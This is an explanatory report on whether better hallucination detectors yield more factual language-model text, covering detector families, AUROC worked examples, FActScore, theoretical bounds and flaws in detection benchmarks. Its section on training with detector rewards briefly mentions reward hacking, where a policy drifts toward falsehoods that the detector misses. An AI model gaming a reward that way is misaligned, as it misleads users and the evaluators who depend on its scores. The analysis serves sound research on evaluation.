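# Do better hallucination detectors lead to more factual text? Detection benchmarks and generative performance compared

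## The question and the two kinds of score

Large language models sometimes write false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores how likely a text is to contain one. Researchers compare detectors on detection benchmarks, which are collections of model outputs already labeled true or false. They compare the models that write the text by asking for free-form answers and measuring how much of each answer is accurate. Many people assume that the two kinds of score rise together, so that better detectors will eventually lead to more factual text.

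*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test case for that assumption. It describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, designed to catch invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing them. The probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) as it appears. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, an older method that samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary, reached 0.71. These scores don't measure whether patients would read fewer invented drug names if a company switched from semantic entropy to the probe in a medical chatbot. That depends on what the chatbot does when the probe flags a name, and on whether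 the model has anything more accurate to write instead.

### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Those answers lack factuality, which is agreement with the world. Other hallucinations lack faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied source, as when a summary reports a profit but the article reports a loss. In the broad sense that covers both, a hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or that its source text or image does not support.

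Faithfulness to a source and factuality can conflict. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news passage that wrongly calls Taylor Swift's album *1989* "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, while one that silently corrects the title is factual but unfaithful. A detector that compares summaries with their sources would flag the correction and pass the error, so a high score on a faithfulness benchmark is at best indirect evidence about factuality. For similar reasons, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that every evaluation should state which reference it checks against and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without this information, the paper notes, a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% is hard to interpret.

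*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition of hallucination, limiting it to inconsistency with the model's training data or its input, and treats factuality as a separate problem. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has not hallucinated. The distinction helps identify where an error came from, though a false sentence misleads the reader either way. It is also harder to apply when only the developer can inspect the training data.

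### The main families of detector

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, defines a detector as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 0 if the response is truthful and 1 if it is a hallucination. In practice, most detectors return a number that is higher when the risk is higher, and the user chooses the cut-off. The unit assessed can be a whole response, a sentence, a claim or a name.

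Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another. *TRUE* (2022) takes the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as a consistency score. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) computes this probability for every pairing of a document sentence with a summary sentence, because entailment models are trained mostly on single sentences and perform poorly on whole documents.

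Sampling-consistency methods don't need a source to check against. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples extra answers to the same request and scores each sentence of the original answer by how poorly the extra answers support it. This is based on the idea that a model tends to repeat what it has learned and vary what it makes up.

Probes can be very simple. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses plain logistic regressions on the activations of one layer of a medical model, taken at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer.

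A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to judge whether a text is accurate. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023), an early example, uses ChatGPT to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source document.

Retrieval-based checkers extract claims from a text, search for evidence on each one and compare the claim with what they find. They are thorough but slow. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

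The families overlap, since SelfCheckGPT can use either an entailment model or a prompted language model to compare its samples. They also need different levels of access to the model being checked. Someone who can only send requests to a closed model can sample it, query a judge model or search the web, but cannot attach a probe to it.

### Scoring a detector

A detector might score ten statements from a model-written biography, four of them false. It gives the false statements 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the true ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. To turn these scores into decisions, the user picks a threshold and flags every statement at or above it. Accuracy is the share of all ten decisions that are right. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false, and recall is the share of false statements that are flagged.

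| Threshold | False statements flagged | True statements flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the three settings would affect the biography very differently. When falsehoods are rare, a detector can also score high accuracy without flagging anything. If one statement in twenty is false, such a detector is 95% accurate.

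AUROC does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Four false and six true statements make 24 pairs. The statements at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all six true ones, the one at 0.6 outscores five and the one at 0.3 outscores four, which makes 21 pairs in the right order and an AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875. Vankadaru and colleagues use an equivalent formula based on ranks:

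$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of false statements, $n_0$ the number of true ones, and $R$ the sum of the false statements' ranks when all the scores are sorted in ascending order. In the example, $R$ is 5 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 31, and the formula again gives 21/24. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It comes from a third way to get the same number, which is to plot recall against the false positive rate (the share of true statements flagged) at every threshold and measure the area under the curve.

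Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it allows a fair comparison between detectors whose scores run on different scales, which is the reason *Grounding Probes* (2026) gives for making it the main metric. The price is that it leaves out how common falsehoods are. At a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of the genuine entities, the best probe of Obeso and colleagues catches about 72% of the invented ones. Apply those rates to 1,000 names of which 50 are invented. The probe catches 36 of the inventions and also flags 95 real names, so an editor who deleted everything flagged would remove more than twice as much truth as falsehood. The AUROC would still be 0.90. (A high AUROC can also reflect surface features of a benchmark's text, which *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for by comparing detectors with a simple text-similarity baseline.)

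### Scoring free-form text

A request such as "tell me about this person's life" has no answer key, and a reply of several paragraphs is rarely all true or all false. Even a single sentence can mix true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen body of knowledge. The study tested biographies against English Wikipedia. Human annotators revised a machine-made list of the facts in each biography, and a separate group labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about four dollars a biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages and has a language model check the facts against them.

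The resulting score for a response $y$, checked against a knowledge source $C$, is its factual precision:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

A biography with twelve claims, nine of which Wikipedia supports, scores 0.75. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the requests it responds to, so refusals are not counted. Min and colleagues illustrate the added detail with two short biographies that score 66.7% and 10%, both of which would get zero under an all-or-nothing label.

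Their definition rests on assumptions that suit biographies better than most text. It weights every claim equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. It also assumes that whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, and that the source does not contradict itself.

This report uses "precision" in two senses. A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, while factual precision is the share of a text's claims that are supported. Detection benchmarks compare detectors on the same text, whereas evaluations of factual precision compare different texts using the same judge, the person or system that decides whether a claim is true.

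Factual precision is an incomplete measure of good writing, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can raise it by refusing more often or saying less. A model can also raise it by padding its answers with true but trivial statements, which *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, lists among the hazards of training against a hallucination rate. It helps to also measure completeness, which is how much of the information needed for a good answer is present, and the answer rate, which is the share of requests the system answers.

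### How a detector can affect text

A detector affects the generated text only when someone acts on its scores. The simplest way is best-of-n, which means sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the best score. A system can also delete or rewrite the passages that the detector flags. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ask the model to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. A blunter option is to abstain. In one experiment, Obeso and colleagues stop the model as soon as any token's score passes a threshold and return "I don't know" or a similar reply. Developers can also steer the model by shifting its activations while it writes, typically along a direction that separates true answers from false ones. Finally, they can train the model on the detector's score. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), the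 reward combines a match to the reference answer with a penalty for estimated hallucination risk.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Laban and colleagues reviewed methods that rewrite summaries and methods that train summarisers on a consistency reward, and concluded that all of them "will naturally benefit from more accurate inconsistency detectors". This expectation is reasonable, but it covers two separate claims, one about a tool attached to a finished model and one about training. Wider discussions often add a third claim, about what models can recognise.

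That last claim is that a model which recognises falsehoods well also writes fewer of them. It concerns two abilities of the same model, not a separate detector. To test it, a researcher would give many models discriminative questions (yes/no or multiple-choice), ask them for free-form text about the same facts, and check whether the models that answer the questions better also write more accurately. The comparison has to hold general ability roughly constant, because larger and better-trained models tend to be better at almost everything. A more convincing experiment would improve only a model's ability to recognise falsehoods and check whether its writing also becomes more accurate.

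It is a separate claim that a better detector improves a fixed generator's output more than a weaker one does. Comparing a system that has a detector with the same system without one could show that the detector helps, but it would not show that raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.90 improves the text further. To test that, the researcher has to compare several detectors of known quality while keeping the generator, the requests, the number of samples and the rule for acting on scores the same. The researcher then checks whether the ranking of the detectors on the benchmark matches the ranking of the texts they lead to, on completeness and answer rate as well as factual precision. The final judge must also be independent of the detectors, because text selected by a system will score well when the same system grades it.

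The claim about training is that a more accurate detector, used as a reward, produces a more factual model. The test resembles the one for a fixed generator but takes far more compute, since each detector needs at least one full training run with the same starting model, data and amount of optimisation. Training changes what the policy (the model in training) writes, so a detector's AUROC on the old model's outputs may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. The policy may also drift towards falsehoods that the detector misses, a form of reward hacking, so a probe that works well for deciding when to abstain could still fail as a reward. An evaluator would therefore need to measure factuality at several points during training, again with an independent judge, and recheck the detector on the policy's new outputs.

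## Why a good detector need not yield a good generator

The most direct theoretical link between recognising falsehoods and writing them is a proof by Kalai and colleagues. It shows that if a model's own probabilities separate valid statements from invalid ones poorly, the model must also write invalid ones, at roughly twice its rate of misclassification. The proof does not guarantee that better detection brings more factual writing.

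### The Is-It-Valid reduction

The proof concerns base models, which are trained only to imitate a large body of text. It starts from a finite set of plausible statements, some valid ($\mathcal V$) and the rest errors ($\mathcal E$). The training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives probability only to valid statements. The base model has a distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to errors.

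Is-It-Valid is a classification problem built on the same set. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the right label for them is "valid". The other half come from $\mathcal E$, where every error has the same chance of appearing. Any base model can serve as a classifier here, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, one divided by the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that this rule gets wrong, then

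$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

The first correction, $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, is small when there are many more possible errors than correct statements. The second, $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)|$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to $\mathcal A$, the group of statements above the threshold, and the probability of that group in the training text.

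The rule can go wrong by passing an error above the threshold or by rejecting a valid statement below it, and the proof treats these cases separately. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, since the errors share half of it equally. If an error lies above the threshold, the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal E|$, which is more than twice its share of the test. With $D$ for the test distribution, this gives

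$$\hat p(\mathcal A \cap \mathcal E) \;\ge\; 2D(\mathcal A \cap \mathcal E)$$

Let $\mathcal B$ be the group at or below the threshold. Valid statements in $\mathcal B$ make up half as much of the test as of the training text, and the training text contains no errors, so $2D(\mathcal B \cap \mathcal V) = p(\mathcal B)$. The model must give $\mathcal B$ a probability of at least $p(\mathcal B) - \delta$. Valid statements can absorb only a little of that, because there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest falls on errors:

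$$\hat p(\mathcal B \cap \mathcal E) \;\ge\; 2D(\mathcal B \cap \mathcal V) - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the bound. With a classification error of 0.10 and corrections of 0.01 and 0.02, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.17.

The bound can be tight, as in the case of a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date has a probability above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

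Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer prompts. The first correction becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For true/false questions that ratio is 1 and the general bound is useless, so they prove another bound for multiple-choice questions with a single right answer. With two options, the error rate is at least the lowest classification error that any model of the same family could reach with any threshold. They also recover a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

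The bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect this of base models because, if $\delta$ were not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss that pretraining minimises. Later training can increase $\delta$. For example, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", makes no errors but is badly calibrated. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product.

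### What the bound leaves open

Rearranged, the inequality puts a ceiling on classification error:

$$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} + \delta\right)$$

A base model that writes few errors must therefore be a good Is-It-Valid classifier. With an error rate of 0.05 and the same corrections as before, it misclassifies at most 4% of the test. But a good classifier need not write few errors. Suppose there are ten valid statements, equally common in the training text, and a million possible errors. A model gives each valid statement a probability of 0.05 and splits the remaining half of its probability equally among ten popular misconceptions. All twenty statements are far above the threshold of one in a million. Both distributions put all their probability on statements above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The rule classifies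 the ten misconceptions as valid and rejects the other 999,990 errors, so the model misclassifies only five test statements in a million, even though half the statements it generates are wrong.

The example works because the test samples evenly from a vast pool of errors, while the model makes the same ten errors repeatedly. Detection benchmarks can have the same flaw. A detector may reject thousands of invented falsehoods that no model would write and still miss the few that a particular model often produces.

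The classifier in the proof is the generator with a threshold on its own probabilities, so replacing an external detector with a better one changes none of the terms in the inequality. The bound also counts a whole response as an error if it contains a single falsehood. For biographies, it limits how many can be free of errors but does not determine their factual precision.

### Outside evidence and missing candidates

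An external detector can be better than the generator because it has evidence the generator lacks. A retrieval-based checker with access to a register of births would separate true birthdays from false ones almost perfectly, while a generator not trained on those birthdays would still have to guess.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show how hard it is for a model to avoid this problem without outside help. They build on Kalai and Vempala's 2023 framework, in which true statements are rare and, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In that setting, a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. The assumption of equal likelihood doesn't hold for a checker that can look things up, because it can find out which unseen statements are true.

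Even a perfect checker can only choose from what the generator offers. If a model gives the right answer with probability $q$, and its samples are independent, the chance of at least one right answer among $n$ is $1-(1-q)^n$. For the unknown birthday, ten samples include the right date only 2.7% of the time. The checker will usually reject all ten, which leaves the system to abstain. If the model were right 30% of the time, ten samples would include the right date 97% of the time, and the same checker would turn a mostly wrong model into a mostly right system. The benefit of a detector therefore depends heavily on the generator. (Training meets a related limit, since a detector that gives every sample the same score offers no signal to learn from.)

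### Information that does not reach the text

A model can also carry information that it doesn't use when it writes, as probes that flag a falsehood while the model is writing it suggest. Kalai and colleagues trace part of this failure to the way developers grade models. Suppose a model's best guess at a date has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores nothing, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining scores none. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.4 and abstaining would be better. The model could estimate its own uncertainty accurately under either scheme, but the first, which is the usual one, trains it to guess. The version of the paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), puts this argument in its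 title.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured how much better a model is at judging answers than at writing them. They fine-tuned language models of several sizes to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary has flaws, and write critiques describing those flaws. Each model learned all the tasks together, which matters for the comparison because a separately trained judge might have had more information than the writer.

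They measured generation by the average quality of a single answer. To measure discrimination, they sampled two answers to the same question, had the model pick the one it judged better, and measured the quality of the pick. The generator-discriminator gap is the difference between the two figures. They avoided plain accuracy for two reasons. Some models write flawed answers far more often than others, which changes the mix of good and flawed answers a judge has to assess. A judge can also score well by learning which questions are hard, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

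They found a consistently positive gap on summarisation and on four artificial tasks, which included adding six-digit numbers and alphabetising words, except where a model could not do the task at all. That exception fits the limit on candidates, since choosing between two wrong answers gains nothing. Where the gap was positive, the models' judgements contained useful information that the models had not used in their first drafts.

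Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques could match the discriminator, choosing between the two answers by how severe human labellers rated each critique. On summarisation, this worked less well than the model's plain yes/no judgement, and larger models did not close the gap, so the models could detect some flaws in summaries that they could not describe. Critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

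The summarisation results depend on human labellers, who often miss flaws. In another part of the study, labellers wrote summaries with deliberate, hard-to-spot flaws. Other labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% with model-written critiques. The models date from 2022 and had only supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the gap may be quite different today. Each comparison is also between using one judge and using none, so it cannot show whether a more accurate judge would help more.

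### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, seems to find the reverse, with models that generate better than they understand. Its claim is about models relative to people. For a task $t$, let $g$ be a score for generation and $u$ a score for understanding. The hypothesis is

$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

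for some reasonably large $\epsilon$. In words, a person who wrote as well as the model would understand such text markedly better.

The study gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 thirteen language datasets in two forms. In one, the model wrote a response and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model chose the correct response from a list. A dataset counted as support if the model matched or beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Ten of the thirteen met that test for at least one model, and seven for both.

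The models' accuracy in choosing the right option depended heavily on how obviously wrong the others were. On XSUM, a news summarisation dataset, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were far off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate throughout. GPT-4's score on a detection benchmark would therefore depend on which kind of alternative the benchmark used.

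In a second experiment, the models wrote text, human checkers confirmed that it was correct, and the models then answered questions about it. The models made frequent errors, and people did better on the same questions. The study assumes, but does not test, that people would be nearly perfect on questions about their own writing.

These results are compatible with those of Saunders and colleagues, who compared a model's first drafts with its own choice between drafts and used no human baseline. The raw scores in *The Generative AI Paradox* do not show that writing is easier for a model than choosing, because the two tasks were scored differently. A written response passes if crowd workers find it acceptable, and many different responses might be, whereas a choice must match the reference answer. Crowd workers may also overlook subtle errors in fluent text, which would inflate the writing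 scores. The study does establish that good output from the models of 2023 was weak evidence that they could recognise good output, so it is risky to infer either ability from the other.

### When detection is possible at all

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could work even with unlimited time and computing power. They imagine a numbered list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world and reveals its true statements one by one, in any order and possibly with repeats, so that every one eventually appears. The detector can check whether a given statement is true in a given world and whether the language model produces it. After each new statement, the detector gives a verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood.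 It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

They prove that such a detector exists only if the list of worlds is identifiable, meaning that some procedure could eventually work out the true world from the same stream of true statements. This condition is demanding, and *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) notes that it fails for regular and context-free languages, two standard families in computer science. Writing true statements is much easier in this setting. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed earlier that for every such list of worlds, a generator can eventually produce only new, true statements, provided each world has infinitely many truths.

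A simple case shows why the two tasks differ. Number all statements, and suppose the even-numbered ones are true in every world. In world 1 the first odd-numbered statement is also true, in world 2 the first two are, and so on, while in one final world everything is true. A generator can recite even-numbered statements and never err. Now ask a detector about a model that produces every statement. The adversary reveals even-numbered statements and the first odd one until the detector reports a hallucination, as it eventually must, because the true world might be world 1. The adversary then adds the second odd statement, waits for the same verdict, and continues in this way. Over time every statement appears, so the true world is the final one and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector keeps reporting that it does. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, the multiples of each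 whole number, but that list is in fact identifiable, because the smallest number to appear eventually reveals the answer. Their theorem doesn't depend on it.)

Detection is the harder task here, whereas Kalai and colleagues argue that generation is harder than classification. The results are compatible because the generator has a different task in each. In the example, it can avoid hallucinating by never writing an odd-numbered statement. For Kalai and colleagues, a base model has to match the whole distribution of its training text, including the parts where it cannot distinguish truth from falsehood. More recently, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for uncountable collections of worlds, tolerating a higher rate of hallucination strictly enlarges the range of collections a generator can handle.

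The impossibility result applies to detectors that are given only true statements. If the adversary must also provide false ones, with correct labels, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every numbered list of worlds. They take this as support for training on expert feedback, but the proof is of little help with practical detectors. It assumes that every statement eventually appears with its label, so the detector can wait for a labelled falsehood that the model also produces. It never has to classify a statement that hasn't yet appeared, which is the main job of a working detector. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

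## What hallucination detection benchmarks measure

Many detection benchmarks use false examples that don't come from the model the detector will check, so a high score may not reflect how well the detector catches that model's errors. Benchmark labels can also be wrong in ways that favour some detectors over others. The best detector for one task or model may be a poor choice for another.

### Where the false examples come from

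Many benchmarks contain falsehoods that a language model wrote on request. For *HaluEval* (2023), one of the most widely used, ChatGPT was told to write hallucinated answers, and a filter kept the difficult ones. The tasks are answering questions about Wikipedia articles, holding conversations and summarizing news, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes *HaluEval*. *HaluEval* also has a separate set of ordinary ChatGPT replies in which human labellers marked the hallucinations.

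Falsehoods written on request are easy to label, but they can differ from those written by mistake. In one *HaluEval* example, the passage places two skyscrapers in New York City, and the false answer puts both in Albany. A model given the passage would seldom make that error.

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to build HaluBench, a benchmark for detecting answers that are unfaithful to a supplied passage. Ravi and colleagues took correct reference answers from four question sets and asked GPT-4o to make some of them wrong through subtle changes. Experts who checked 200 examples agreed with about 94% of the labels. Ravi and colleagues also added 10,000 questions from *HaluEval* and 900 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that various models wrote from retrieved documents and in which people marked the errors. About two-thirds of HaluBench therefore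 comes from *HaluEval* and only 6% from RAGTruth.

They also trained a detector, Lynx, by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B on 2,400 examples, half of them with altered answers. Its accuracy depends on where the errors came from:

| Part of HaluBench | Source of the false answers | Llama-3-70B | Lynx (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | GPT-4o edits | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| FinanceBench | GPT-4o edits | 72.7% | 81.4% |
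| CovidQA | GPT-4o edits | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o edits | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| RAGTruth | Models' own mistakes | 83.8% | 80.2% |

Overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 87.4%, but it fell on RAGTruth, the only part made up of natural errors. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth responses contain a hallucination, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 82.2%, two points higher than Lynx. Lynx may still rank these responses better than chance, because accuracy depends on the cut-off for flagging a response. When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 85.8%, so the model could learn to catch more natural errors than it had from training on mostly invented ones.

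Collecting real outputs doesn't settle the matter, because researchers still choose which ones to keep. Suppose they keep only the outputs on which two detectors disagree. Exactly one detector is right each time, so the two accuracies must average 50%, however good both detectors are on ordinary text. (The yes/no questions about images in the next section raise a similar problem, since the scores depend on which absent objects the questions name.)

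A benchmark's task also affects what it measures. *HalluMix* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks focus heavily on question answering, often with single-word reference answers. Checking a biography that gives the wrong date for a real event is a different problem, because the detector has to find one false detail among many true ones.

### Detectors that read supplied answers

Many probe studies feed a model a finished answer and record its activations as it processes the text, a practice called teacher forcing. If different writers produced the true and false answers, a probe can learn to tell the writers apart. *PARALLAX*, which compares 22 detectors on six benchmarks, argues that such flaws explain much of the field's apparent progress. It classes four of the six as teacher-forced: *HaluEval*, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and sets of medical and legal questions.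 It says the prompts in these benchmarks contain both the correct answer and the false one, but *aiXamine* describes each *HaluEval* prompt as containing only one of them.

The main control in *PARALLAX* is a score based only on words:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts weighted towards rare words, and the cosine measures how much two such lists overlap. This control has no access to the model, but it reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on *HaluEval*, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on the medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The study flags a detector's result as a possible artefact if it doesn't beat the control by at least 0.05.

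The study also reran one test with generated answers. DRIFT, a new probe that reads how activations change between layers, scored 0.96 on the supplied *HaluEval* answers and 0.62 on freely generated ones. This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it doesn't fully isolate the artefact, because a model's own errors may be harder to detect than ChatGPT's deliberate ones. Either way, the score on supplied answers was a poor guide to the score on generated text.

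The word-based control is less convincing. It uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector never sees. If the correct examples are the reference answers, they match perfectly, and the control can separate them from false ones even when both have the same style. A classifier that read only the answers would be a fairer control. If the cue is so easy to find, it is also odd that SAPLMA, an older probe that reads a single layer, scored only 0.54 on *HaluEval*.

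*PARALLAX* puts the inflation at up to 0.43, but the largest drop it demonstrates is the 0.34 for DRIFT. Its tables do include a figure of 0.431, but that is the gain from combining several probes on the medical questions, not a before-and-after comparison. The paper also gives conflicting AUROCs for DRIFT on the medical questions, with 0.55 in the main results, 0.89 in a table of statistical checks and 0.40 in a table on transfer between benchmarks.

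The other two benchmarks, RAGTruth and HaluBench, are the study's examples of live generation, where a model writes freely and labels come later. *PARALLAX* reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, close to guessing, but its results table contains two exceptions. A probe that measures how much activations vary between samples scored 0.78, and PRISM, which first prompts the model to consider whether the text is true, scored 0.39. If these scores come from the held-out fifth of the data, about 100 responses, guessing would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, well below 0.78.

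Li and colleagues found much stronger detection on RAGTruth than *PARALLAX* did. They had four smaller models write their own responses to RAGTruth's requests, and SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78. MIND, a probe that needs no human labels, reached 0.84 on one model. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA scored 0.46 and MIND scored 0.51. RAGTruth's expert labels apply to responses by earlier models, so the probes in *PARALLAX* apparently used activations from a model that hadn't written the responses. A model's activations may reveal more when it makes the error itself. The labels differ too, since Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, whose labels may be easier to predict than those of human experts. Neither study separates these explanations, so the near-chance scores in *PARALLAX* don't establish that probes fail on natural errors.

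On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both score 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and average 0.88 across twelve models. *PARALLAX* treats this as genuine detection in freely generated text, but most of HaluBench consists of supplied answers. If the 500 examples it used have the same mix of sources as the full benchmark, about 335 came from *HaluEval*, which the study sets aside as contaminated, and about 30 came from RAGTruth, where the same probes did no better than guessing. The word control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's results table but about 0.50 in a diagram.

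The two probes still beat that control by 0.14, so word overlap probably doesn't explain everything. The probes may also draw on the model's ability to compare an answer with a passage. Ravi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, prompted to make this comparison, judged 86.5% of HaluBench correctly. But the 0.91 is evidence only about checking answers that someone else supplied, which is a different task from catching one's own errors.

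### Labels that favour short answers

When a model writes its own answers, someone has to label them. A common shortcut is ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by word overlap. If $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order (with or without gaps), and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Studies often label an answer as a hallucination if $F$ is below 0.3. If the reference is one word and a correct answer contains it among $n$ words, then $F = 2/(n+1)$, which drops below 0.3 once the answer has six words. For example, the answer "The capital of France is Paris" counts as a hallucination when the reference is "Paris". The wrong answer "14 May 1964" scores 0.67 against the reference "12 May 1964" and passes.

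*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much this matters. The study had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer three sets of questions, then scored six detectors against ROUGE labels and again against labels from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches:

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | How many dimensions the activations use | 0.925 | 0.678 |
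| EigenScore | Consistency of activations across samples | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model finds its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across samples | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| LN-Entropy | Average uncertainty across samples | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | Spread of activations in one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, so a developer who trusted the ROUGE labels would have picked the wrong detector. The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but this is a percentage of the lower, final score. The fall is 31% of the starting score. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy barely changed.

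Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers ROUGE had labelled hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge had labelled hallucinations. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so the 40% figure probably understates ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers. Measured against the judge's labels across all the answers, ROUGE's precision was 73% for Llama and 63% for Mistral. The judge's labels are an imperfect standard, since about a quarter of the hallucinations it flagged in the human check were mistaken.

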